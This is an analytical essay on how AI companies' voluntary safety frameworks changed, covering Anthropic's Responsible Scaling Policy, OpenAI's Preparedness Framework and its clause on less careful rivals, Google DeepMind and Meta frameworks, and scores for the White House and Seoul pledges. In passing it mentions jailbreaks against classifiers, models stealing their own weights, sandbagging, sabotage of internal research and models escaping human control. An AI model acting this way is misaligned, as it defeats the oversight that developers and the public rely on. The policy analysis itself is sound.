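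Seven of the twelve changes loosened the policy and three tightened it, but the count matters less than how soon each change would affect Anthropic's work. Two of the three tighter rules concerned abilities that Anthropic did not think its models had yet. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a threshold for state weapons programmes that referred to ASL-4 safeguards Anthropic had not yet written, so adding it placed little burden on the company. The looser rules mostly affected tests that Anthropic was already running or safeguards that it would soon have to build.

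Several of the loosened rules had faults. Promising a sixfold buffer is useless if the company cannot measure it, and a rushed test may give false comfort. Requiring Anthropic to argue that a model is safely below a threshold also rightly puts the burden of proof on the company. But outsiders can hardly check whether that argument is good enough, whereas they can check whether Anthropic ran a test within three months.

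Version 2.0 kept the pause in a softer form. If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could approve simpler measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures were adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to go beyond the simpler measures. Version 2.0 dropped the promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside critique, points out that the new version also left out a risk that containment had covered, that of a model stealing its own weights, although the old ASL-3 rules hardly dealt with this.

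The promise to define levels in advance led to a public dispute. The journalist Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model before defining ASL-4, despite promising in 2023 to define it first. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although the changelog lists the promise's removal under version 2.1, five months later. Anthropic then replied that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but noted that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to give early warning. Anthropic had thus kept part of the promise, and it had assessed the new model against the higher thresholds before releasing it.

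### ASL-3 takes effect

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that Opus 4 did better than earlier models on tasks such as acquiring a virus. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer, told TIME that it might be possible to use the model to synthesise something like COVID.

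Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, and it called the new safeguards precautionary. But since version 2.0, the policy had required the same safeguards for models above the threshold and for models that Anthropic could not show were safely below it. The policy therefore constrained the company, which was the first of its four purposes. Anthropic had also started preparing after its previous model came close enough to the threshold to cause concern.

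The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, prompting tricks that reliably get a model to ignore its restrictions, because making a weapon takes many difficult steps and an attacker would need help repeatedly. A single leaked fact, such as the formula for sarin, matters much less. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, monitored black markets for them, and planned to fix any it found within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with legitimate uses could get exemptions.

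Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists more than 100 security controls. One required employees to get a second person's approval before accessing the model weights. A more unusual one limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. If the limit were one megabyte per second and the weights took up one terabyte, copying them out would take more than eleven days, which would give a security team time to notice. Anthropic's limits were still preliminary in May 2025, and it expected to have to lower them to make theft very difficult.

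Anthropic did not say how much these measures cost. It reported that the classifiers needed a "moderate" amount of extra computing, and it expected them to block some harmless requests. It had 5.2% of its staff working on security and related matters, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had thought ASL-3 would require. It said that stricter checks on code had not significantly slowed its engineers. In 2026 Anthropic described the overall cost to its operations as "reasonable".

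These accounts come from Anthropic, which wants other companies to copy its safeguards and so has reason to present them as affordable. Still, a filter against bioweapons turns away few paying customers, and some other companies later introduced similar ones. In terms of the two-company example, the safeguards had a moderate cost and probably lost Anthropic few sales. Anthropic did not face the much harder test of its promise, holding back a finished model for six months, because it judged its safeguards ready in time for the release.

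Opus 4 did little to serve the third purpose, building agreement about risk. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, which also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. Anthropic could apply safeguards despite this uncertainty, but it had only weak evidence to persuade others to do the same.

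### The insiders Anthropic left out

The classifiers do not protect stolen weights, so ASL-3 also required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most would-be thieves, including its own employees. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to control most of the risk from insiders, excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic narrowed this promise in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Among insiders, ASL-3 now required protection only against "basic" ones, who have no access to systems that process the weights. It no longer covered "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access, and are therefore the employees best placed to steal a model. The terms refer to access rather than skill, so even a skilled hacker counts as a basic insider without such access.

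Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote and gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to this risk. For a model able to do a junior AI researcher's job, it was mainly worried that the model might sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without theft.

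The argument about weapons is plausible but incomplete. One theft is enough to put a model in circulation permanently, and a thief who wanted it for commercial reasons might then pass it on. Outside attackers also often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company can't easily protect itself well against criminal gangs if its safeguards don't cover the employees with the most useful accounts. The argument about AI research is weaker, because a less careful company or a hostile state could use a stolen model to speed up its own work.

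Critics concluded from the timing that Anthropic had lowered the standard to what it could meet. Lovely considered this a more significant retreat than the one on ASL-4. If Anthropic had decided before 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and its controls met only the new standard, it would have been breaching its own policy until the revision. There are also innocent explanations, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because Anthropic explained why it did not need the protection the old standard required, but did not say whether it had that protection in place. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

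The two accounts could both be true, because a company facing a deadline looks hard at its most burdensome requirements and may honestly conclude that one is not worth the trouble. That conclusion would have been more convincing if Anthropic had reached it in October 2024, when it rewrote the whole policy but kept the stricter rule. Feasibility most likely played some part in the decision, although there is no direct proof.

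Anthropic published a comparison of the old and new wording, but the change does not appear to have been hard to make. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust was due to have appointed three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, yet Lovely found only four directors on the company's website in May 2025. A spokesperson told Lovely that Anthropic was rigorous about revising its commitments, but Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a later commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

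Anthropic did not cite competitors as a reason for any of the changes in the table. Competition probably still affected what it could promise, since a company with no rivals could have held back Opus 4 until it met the old standard without losing many customers. A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely in February 2024 that voluntary rules would work for a time, until companies got close to human-level AI and competitive pressure took over.

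## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI published its first frontier safety framework on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. That beta version made no exception for careless rivals. In the second version, published on 15 April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer had a dangerous model without comparable protection.

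### The beta version

OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included models copying themselves or doing AI research unaided. It graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, but admitted that these levels were speculative. For weapons, a low-risk model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A medium-risk model helped experts make a known weapon, and a high-risk one helped anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course. For persuasion, the scale ran from a model as convincing as a low-quality article to one that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests.

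OpenAI planned to score each model with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below in every category, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. For example, a model that could teach a biology student to make a weapon would score high without safeguards, but OpenAI could release it once filters brought the score down to medium.

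A Preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. The group made recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate made the decisions. The chief executive also appointed the group and could act without it, though the board could overrule him. OpenAI promised to have qualified outsiders audit its test results.

### What changed in 2025

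| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Release | Risk with safeguards must be medium or below | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
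| Further development | Risk with safeguards must be high or below | A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, which stops until OpenAI has specified them |
| Judging safeguards | Repeat the capability tests with safeguards on | Write a Safeguards Report |
| Outside checks | Third parties will audit test results | Third parties will test a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it |
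| Careless rivals | No exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on four conditions |

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools available in about 2021. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's framework.

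Five other abilities became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. They include autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and help with nuclear weapons. OpenAI said nobody could fully study the last of these without classified information.

OpenAI put persuasion on neither list. It said that persuasion did not meet the criteria, without specifying which one, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought this was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher at another organisation told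 them that the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. However, investigations begin only once people are using a model, and under the framework's second version no test result on persuasion obliges OpenAI to hold a model back.

OpenAI's old framework ruled out releasing models that scored above medium risk, but it applied that limit to the score with safeguards on, so OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous abilities behind good enough filters. Dropping the low and medium levels therefore mattered less than it seemed from Goldman and Kahn's report, which said that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models.

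The larger change was in how OpenAI judges those filters. It previously repeated the capability tests on the protected model, which mostly showed whether the model refused a plain request. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that users can often get round such refusals with a jailbreak. OpenAI now uses a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. This method is better, but OpenAI gave up a fixed limit in adopting it. It does not say how much remaining risk is acceptable, so almost any decision could satisfy the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" that risk.

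On outside audits, the forum post describes the new wording as "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored its earlier promise.

### The clause on rivals

The clause applies if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has promised. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

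1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI said the last condition was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." Anthropic's October 2024 clause had no such condition. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not promise to press for regulation if it used its clause.

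OpenAI was following a common practice. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic did so in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in February 2025. Without the clause, OpenAI would have held itself to a stricter rule than most of its main competitors, though it did not give this as a reason. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the clause under responding to shifts in the frontier landscape, and the framework itself mentions the growing number of companies building frontier models.

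Another passage in the framework may matter more than the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" by reviewing other companies' models above the thresholds and the public evidence about their safeguards. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards. Unlike the clause, this passage does not require OpenAI to announce anything or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI does not explain how the two provisions fit together. If the group can accept weaker safeguards in its ordinary work, the company may never need the clause's stricter procedure.

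### The case for following a rival down

The argument for the clause relies on marginal risk. Applied to weapons, it has four premises:

1. A rival's model can help an attacker as much as OpenAI's can, and has weaker safeguards.
2. Attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it.
3. Having OpenAI's model as well would not help them much more.
4. Strict safeguards have costs, such as delays and refusals of legitimate requests.

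If the first three are true, OpenAI's strict safeguards prevent little harm, because an attacker they stop will succeed elsewhere. If the fourth is also true, OpenAI can save the cost of the safeguards without making the world much more dangerous.

The first premise is hard to establish. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and a company knows far less about a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues note that published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and that companies keep some safeguards confidential. They also warn that a company under competitive pressure may overrate its own safeguards and underrate a rival's.

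They also question the second premise. An attacker may use the best-known model, which is a particular problem if that model is OpenAI's. Switching models is usually easy, but running a downloadable one can take hardware and skill. They think the third premise is unlikely to hold, because an attacker can get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

The argument also works only for deliberate misuse. If two careless models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escaped would be almost 2%, so the second model would add nearly as much risk as the first. OpenAI's clause applies the same terms to weapons and to AI self-improvement, where loss of control is one of the main concerns.

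The argument is most convincing when a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model. OpenAI can then test the model thoroughly, and nobody can recall the copies. If the model runs only on the rival's own computers, the rival could repair its filters the following week. The clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, where the argument is weakest because attackers would have to steal the model to use it.

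The clause could also discourage carelessness, because a company has less to gain from cutting its safeguards if it expects its rivals to respond by cutting theirs. However, OpenAI said only that it "could" adjust, which is a weak threat. Its promise to remain more protective weakens the threat further, because the careless company would keep part of its advantage.

Williams and colleagues add a legal reason for caution. They imagine a worker who becomes ill after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. An AI company would also struggle to claim that a harm was unforeseeable if it had recognised the danger, protected against it and then reduced the protection.

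### Three companies, five small steps

An example with invented numbers shows what happens if every company adopts OpenAI's clause. Companies A, B and C have equally capable models, and their filters stop 95%, 90% and 80% of attempts to get help with a weapon. At each company, 100 attackers make one attempt each. At the start, 35 attempts succeed (5 + 10 + 20).

A notices that C is less careful and lowers its own filter to 81%, one percentage point above C's. This adds 14 successes, less than 5% of all attempts, so A judges that the overall risk has not risen meaningfully. B does the same, which adds 9. C cannot use the clause, because neither rival is less careful. But suppose C cannot see all of its rivals' safeguards and wrongly believes they stop only 70% of attempts. C lowers its filter to 71%, and A and B then lower theirs to 72%.

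The table gives the number of successful attackers after each step, under three assumptions about how they behave.

| Step | Filters of A, B, C | Each attacker uses one company | All use the weakest model | All try every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95%, 90%, 80% | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| A lowers | 81%, 90%, 80% | 49 | 60 | 125 |
| B lowers | 81%, 81%, 80% | 58 | 60 | 143 |
| C lowers by mistake | 81%, 81%, 71% | 67 | 87 | 160 |
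| A lowers again | 72%, 81%, 71% | 76 | 87 | 176 |
| B lowers again | 72%, 72%, 71% | 85 | 87 | 190 |

If all the attackers go straight to the weakest model, the marginal-risk argument is right about A and B. Neither company's reductions make any difference, and all the extra harm comes from C's mistake.

If attackers stay with one company, no step adds more than 14 successes, yet the total rises from 35 to 85. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

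The last column assumes that attackers try all three models and that the filters fail independently, so an attacker fails only if all three filters work. At the start, the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68%, so 95 of the 300 succeed. By the end, it is 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.71, or 37%, and 190 succeed. Attackers can switch freely in this case too, but the reductions by A and B still do harm because a second or third filter sometimes lets through what the weakest one stopped.

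OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above the rival's limits the damage. If all three companies kept that promise and judged one another correctly, their safeguards would fall no lower than C's original 80%. The limit fails when a company underestimates its rivals' safeguards, as C did, or when a newcomer with worse safeguards enters the market and lowers the limit for everyone. OpenAI could guard against a slow build-up of reductions by adding up every company's reductions since a fixed date before deciding whether the total was meaningful. Its biology threshold already uses a fixed date.

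### What an outsider could check

Outsiders could easily verify only that OpenAI had made an announcement. If it lowered its safeguards without announcing it, they would have to find out from a leak or from differences between its successive safety reports. OpenAI's employees can check more, because they can request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information.

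If a rival had released its model, independent researchers could test whether it was dangerous and poorly protected. But they might not know which model to test, because the clause does not require OpenAI to name the rival or publish its evidence about the model.

Researchers could also try the same jailbreaks on both companies' models to find out which was better protected, but they could not see how well either company guarded its weights or how quickly its staff caught misuse. OpenAI promises to share information on this point but does not say with whom.

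Outsiders could not check OpenAI's judgement that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, because OpenAI does not say how it would measure overall risk or give a figure for what counts as a meaningful increase.

### Criticism, and two episodes in the same spring

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure rather than safety drove the company's decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. But he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. None of these critics pointed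 to customers leaving over the change.

The forum post was more favourable to the clause than Tegmark or Marcus were. Its author did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival, but thought a public promise to do so was better than none. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. This is an advantage, because a company whose rules don't let it lower its standard may lower it in secret.

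In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined whether each provision of the framework allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. They found that the framework does not demand that OpenAI evaluate any risk, and that the chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it, and they concluded that the framework guarantees no safety measures.

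Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is materially only a PDF file, but this is true of every company's voluntary standard. The chief executive's power is a weakness more specific to OpenAI's framework, though it dates from the beta version and the board can still reverse his decisions. Coggins and colleagues also treat the clause on rivals as support for the view that developers will race to the bottom without regulation. The clause shows that OpenAI wanted the freedom to follow a rival, which is weaker evidence than if it had actually lowered its requirements.

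OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week as the new framework but did not publish a safety report for it, saying the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI had promised to publish its findings with "each frontier model release", so it may have kept its word. But the framework gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models without defining the term, so OpenAI can decide when it has to publish a report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish.

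GPT-4.1 probably did not pose a catastrophic danger. According to the framework, OpenAI's tests had shown that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. But because OpenAI published no report on GPT-4.1, outsiders had to take the company's word that this was true of that model.

The other episode was about how long OpenAI spent on testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". The framework similarly argues that OpenAI was releasing better models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies to check those tests.

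The framework sets no minimum time for testing, so if competition shortens the time available, safety work can suffer without OpenAI changing the framework or using its clause on rivals. According to the forum post, OpenAI had previously rushed its tests to avoid delaying a release. Shorter reviews do not prove that OpenAI had become less careful, though, because automated tests can be quicker without being worse.

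### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

OpenAI is not known to have announced an adjustment under the clause. None of the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November 2026 has a title that suggests one. The framework was still in use during 2026. In May, when OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties, it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

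OpenAI's best-known decisions under the framework that autumn tightened safeguards, whereas the clause allows the company to loosen them. In September it rated a model called Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Astra was its first model at that level, and the rating meant stronger safeguards, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. In November it gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

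Perhaps no rival's conduct met the clause's conditions. OpenAI may also have been reluctant to use the clause because it would have had to tell the public it was lowering its safeguards. Rivals' weaker safeguards could still have influenced OpenAI's decisions, since the Safety Advisory Group can take them into account without any announcement.

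## The White House and Seoul commitments and how far companies kept them

Governments have twice persuaded groups of AI companies to make joint safety pledges. At the White House in July 2023, companies made eight commitments on testing, security and openness. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Both pledges were voluntary and set no penalty for breaking them. A joint pledge could reassure companies about their rivals, but only if each company can see whether the others are keeping it.

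### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed at the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders probe their models for dangerous abilities, which is known as red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
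3. protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House commitments had no deadline and were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The first seven companies limited theirs to models more powerful than those already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The commitments therefore applied mainly to the leading companies, and a company that only matched GPT-4 had no obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that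 nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

The Seoul pledge was more specific. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) named sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Each was to publish a framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. It had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay within them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds.

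That promise made no exception for careless rivals, so on paper each of the sixteen companies had agreed to stop even if others continued. But each company wrote its own thresholds and could base them on any "relevant risk factors", which could include what rivals had already released. A company could also change its approach if it publicly explained why, and it could sometimes withhold sensitive commercial information.

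There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep the Seoul commitments. At the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

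### How frameworks spread

Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in late 2023, and Google DeepMind published the third in May 2024. By early 2026, GovAI counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic in publishing one. These companies may have been copying a competitor or doing what governments asked, and there is evidence for both.

Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, according to GovAI, and the clearest sign of copying is how similar the rules are. Anthropic had promised to test its models at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning. Two companies would be unlikely to arrive at such similar rules independently.

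The publication dates suggest that governments prompted companies to release their safety frameworks. OpenAI (2023) announced its framework in October 2023, in a progress report on its White House commitments written for the Bletchley summit. OpenAI was also thinking about Anthropic's approach, since it explained that it had avoided the name Responsible Scaling Policy because a model's abilities can jump without any increase in scale. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework four days before the Seoul pledge. Meta released its framework on 3 February 2025, more than sixteen months after Anthropic's but only a week before the French summit, and Meta (2025) described it as being in line with the Seoul commitments. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the same month.

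Most of the later frameworks probably appeared when they did because of the Seoul deadline, and imitation explains much of their content. The two causes reinforced each other, since governments were asking for something that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already shown to be possible. More recently, the law has become a third cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

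### What three companies do at a threshold

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model approached a threshold before the right safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" release or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. In the second, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote only that its response "may involve" a hold. The third version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, dropped the sentence and doesn't mention a pause. Google still requires an acceptable level of risk before it releases a model and adequate security before it develops one further, so failing either test would still mean waiting, but Google decides what is acceptable.

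Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, was stricter in other ways. Google added lower thresholds for models that could cause "significant" rather than "severe" harm. It also recommended stronger security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, to protect them against well-resourced criminals and Google's own employees. A year earlier, Anthropic had largely excluded from its own standard the threat posed by the employees best placed to steal a model. A GovAI researcher's commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed both of Google's changes but noted that Google does not specify who can block a release. Version 3.1 was still the latest on the company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, at the end of July 2026.

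Meta's first framework had three risk levels. Meta would release a "moderate" model, would not release a "high" one until safeguards had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a "critical" one. A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce that risk. In April 2026 Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new instruction for critical models is "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue developing them only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

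The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that have weakened or abandoned promises to pause. This criticism is only partly fair to Meta. Stopping unless the risk falls is the same rule as continuing only if it falls, and elsewhere in the new framework Meta specifies that the risk must fall to the moderate level. Meta also widened the rule by classifying a model as critical if merely continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, and by adding loss of human control to the risks covered.

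Meta also gives an example of a numerical standard, which few companies do. On a test of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when the requests come with typical jailbreaks. Outsiders could check such a standard, but it is low, since a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to one in five plain requests and three in five jailbroken ones.

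xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a stricter-looking target in August 2025: its models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests about biological and chemical weapons. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about release. They concluded that the thresholds were "effectively non-binding".

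### Whether rivals may lower the bar

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has given rivals' conduct more weight over time. The first version made no exception based on what rivals did. Under the second, Google could recommend weaker security for a model if widely available models had similar abilities and had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". By version 3.1, Google could do so if comparable public models had weaker security, regardless of whether those models had contributed to severe risks.

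In version 3.0, Google also began to justify releasing its own models by arguing that they add little risk when other public models have weak safeguards. This marginal-risk argument resembles OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, but Google does not promise to announce when it relies on the argument or to stay more protective than the rival. For models that could accelerate AI research, Google does not list rivals' models among the factors it considers when judging safeguards for release. This makes sense, because the marginal-risk argument works only for deliberate misuse. But even for these models, Google may accept security that only matches what others apply.

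Meta moved in the opposite direction. Its first framework covered only harms that nobody could cause "with existing tools and resources", and those tools might have included a rival's latest model. The 2026 version limits the comparison to tools and resources "without access to general-purpose AI", so a competitor's chatbot no longer makes Meta's model count as less dangerous. Meta still compares its models with similar ones when it plans its tests.

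Google and Meta compete in the same market, yet within seven months they revised this rule in opposite directions, so competitive pressure alone cannot have determined the changes. Williams and colleagues did not name xAI among the companies whose frameworks refer to competitors' models. xAI would gain little from an exception that applies when rivals are careless if its own thresholds do not bind it.

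### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

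The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those eleven hardly develop models of their own, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

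Companies did best where disclosure helped them or took little effort. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also advertises them, but only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies earned those points automatically because they made no such models.

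The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so the study suggests that the first group's business practices may already have fitted the commitments better. The study did not score the companies' conduct before they signed, so it can't show how much the pledge changed their behavior, and a company could score well by carrying on as before.

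### Scores for the frameworks

METR's survey of twelve companies with frameworks includes ten of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul pledge. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The promise to publish a framework applied to every signatory, though some of the six might argue that they had no frontier model to regulate, since the pledge defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The count is also generous, because it treats a weaker framework like xAI's the same as Anthropic's.

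The *AI Safety Index* also assesses quality. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The table combines the Future of Life Institute's grades and scores with overall scores from a year earlier, taken from its *AI Safety Index* (2025). A straight C is worth 2.0 and a straight A 4.0.

| Company | Original Seoul signatory | Published framework | Grade for framework, 2026 | Overall score, July 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 |
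|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | Not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | Not graded | 0.33 |

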